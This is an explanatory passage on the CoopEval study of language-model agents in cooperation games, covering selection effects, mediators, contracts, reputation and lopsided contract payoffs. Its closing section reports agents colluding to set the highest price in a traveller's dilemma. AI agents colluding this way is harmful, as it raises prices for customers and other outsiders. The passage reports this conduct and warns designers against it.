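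### What selection did to the scores

Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, because the others exploited them, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated with each other earned the most and became more common, which raised the scores to nearly 1. Tewolde and colleagues did not calculate this for reputation because players kept changing partners, which left no fixed pairings to score.

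Selection changed how common each model was but not how any model played, and it made the population less varied. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, three of the six models were outcompeted by the others. A score near 1 after selection is therefore weaker evidence of how the models play with unfamiliar partners than the average score before selection.

Averages across players can also hide a bad deal for one of them. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Tests of agents that can sign contracts should therefore include unfair proposals, and the agent should reject any that would leave it worse off than having no contract.

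### When a fallback is not enough

Communication is the first thing to try when a partner defects because it doubts the agent, provided the two are likely to meet again and can see each other's moves. The agent can state its rule before the game and then follow it. Messages alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once between selfish players, because defecting earns more whatever either player says.

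If δ is too low for any punishment to deter defection, the designer needs to change the payoffs with a contract or use a mediator to make the players' moves depend on each other. Contracts and mediators are also worth considering for larger groups and for partners that change too often to retaliate against. Reputation records are another option when partners change that often, but the CoopEval results give little reason to rely on them with language models unless the models first learn to use them.

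Mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts to follow its published plan. It also fails if agents don't understand that delegating is safe, which was a problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Contracts require someone to enforce the payments and something of value the players can transfer. The models accepted winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators, which explains much of the difference between the two average scores.

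### Cooperation that harms others

All these mechanisms can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. In CoopEval's traveller's dilemma, the players are two sellers who each set a price. A score of 1 means that both charge 5, the highest price, although competition would bring the price down to 2. After selection, the sellers reached a price of 5 whether the mechanism was repetition, mediation or contracts. Their customers would pay more as a result, as in the price collusion described earlier.

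Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation is not always desirable, because agents can cooperate in ways that harm customers or other outsiders. Designers should therefore include outsiders' payoffs in every test, and should not offer a mediator or contract to agents that profit from outsiders' losses.
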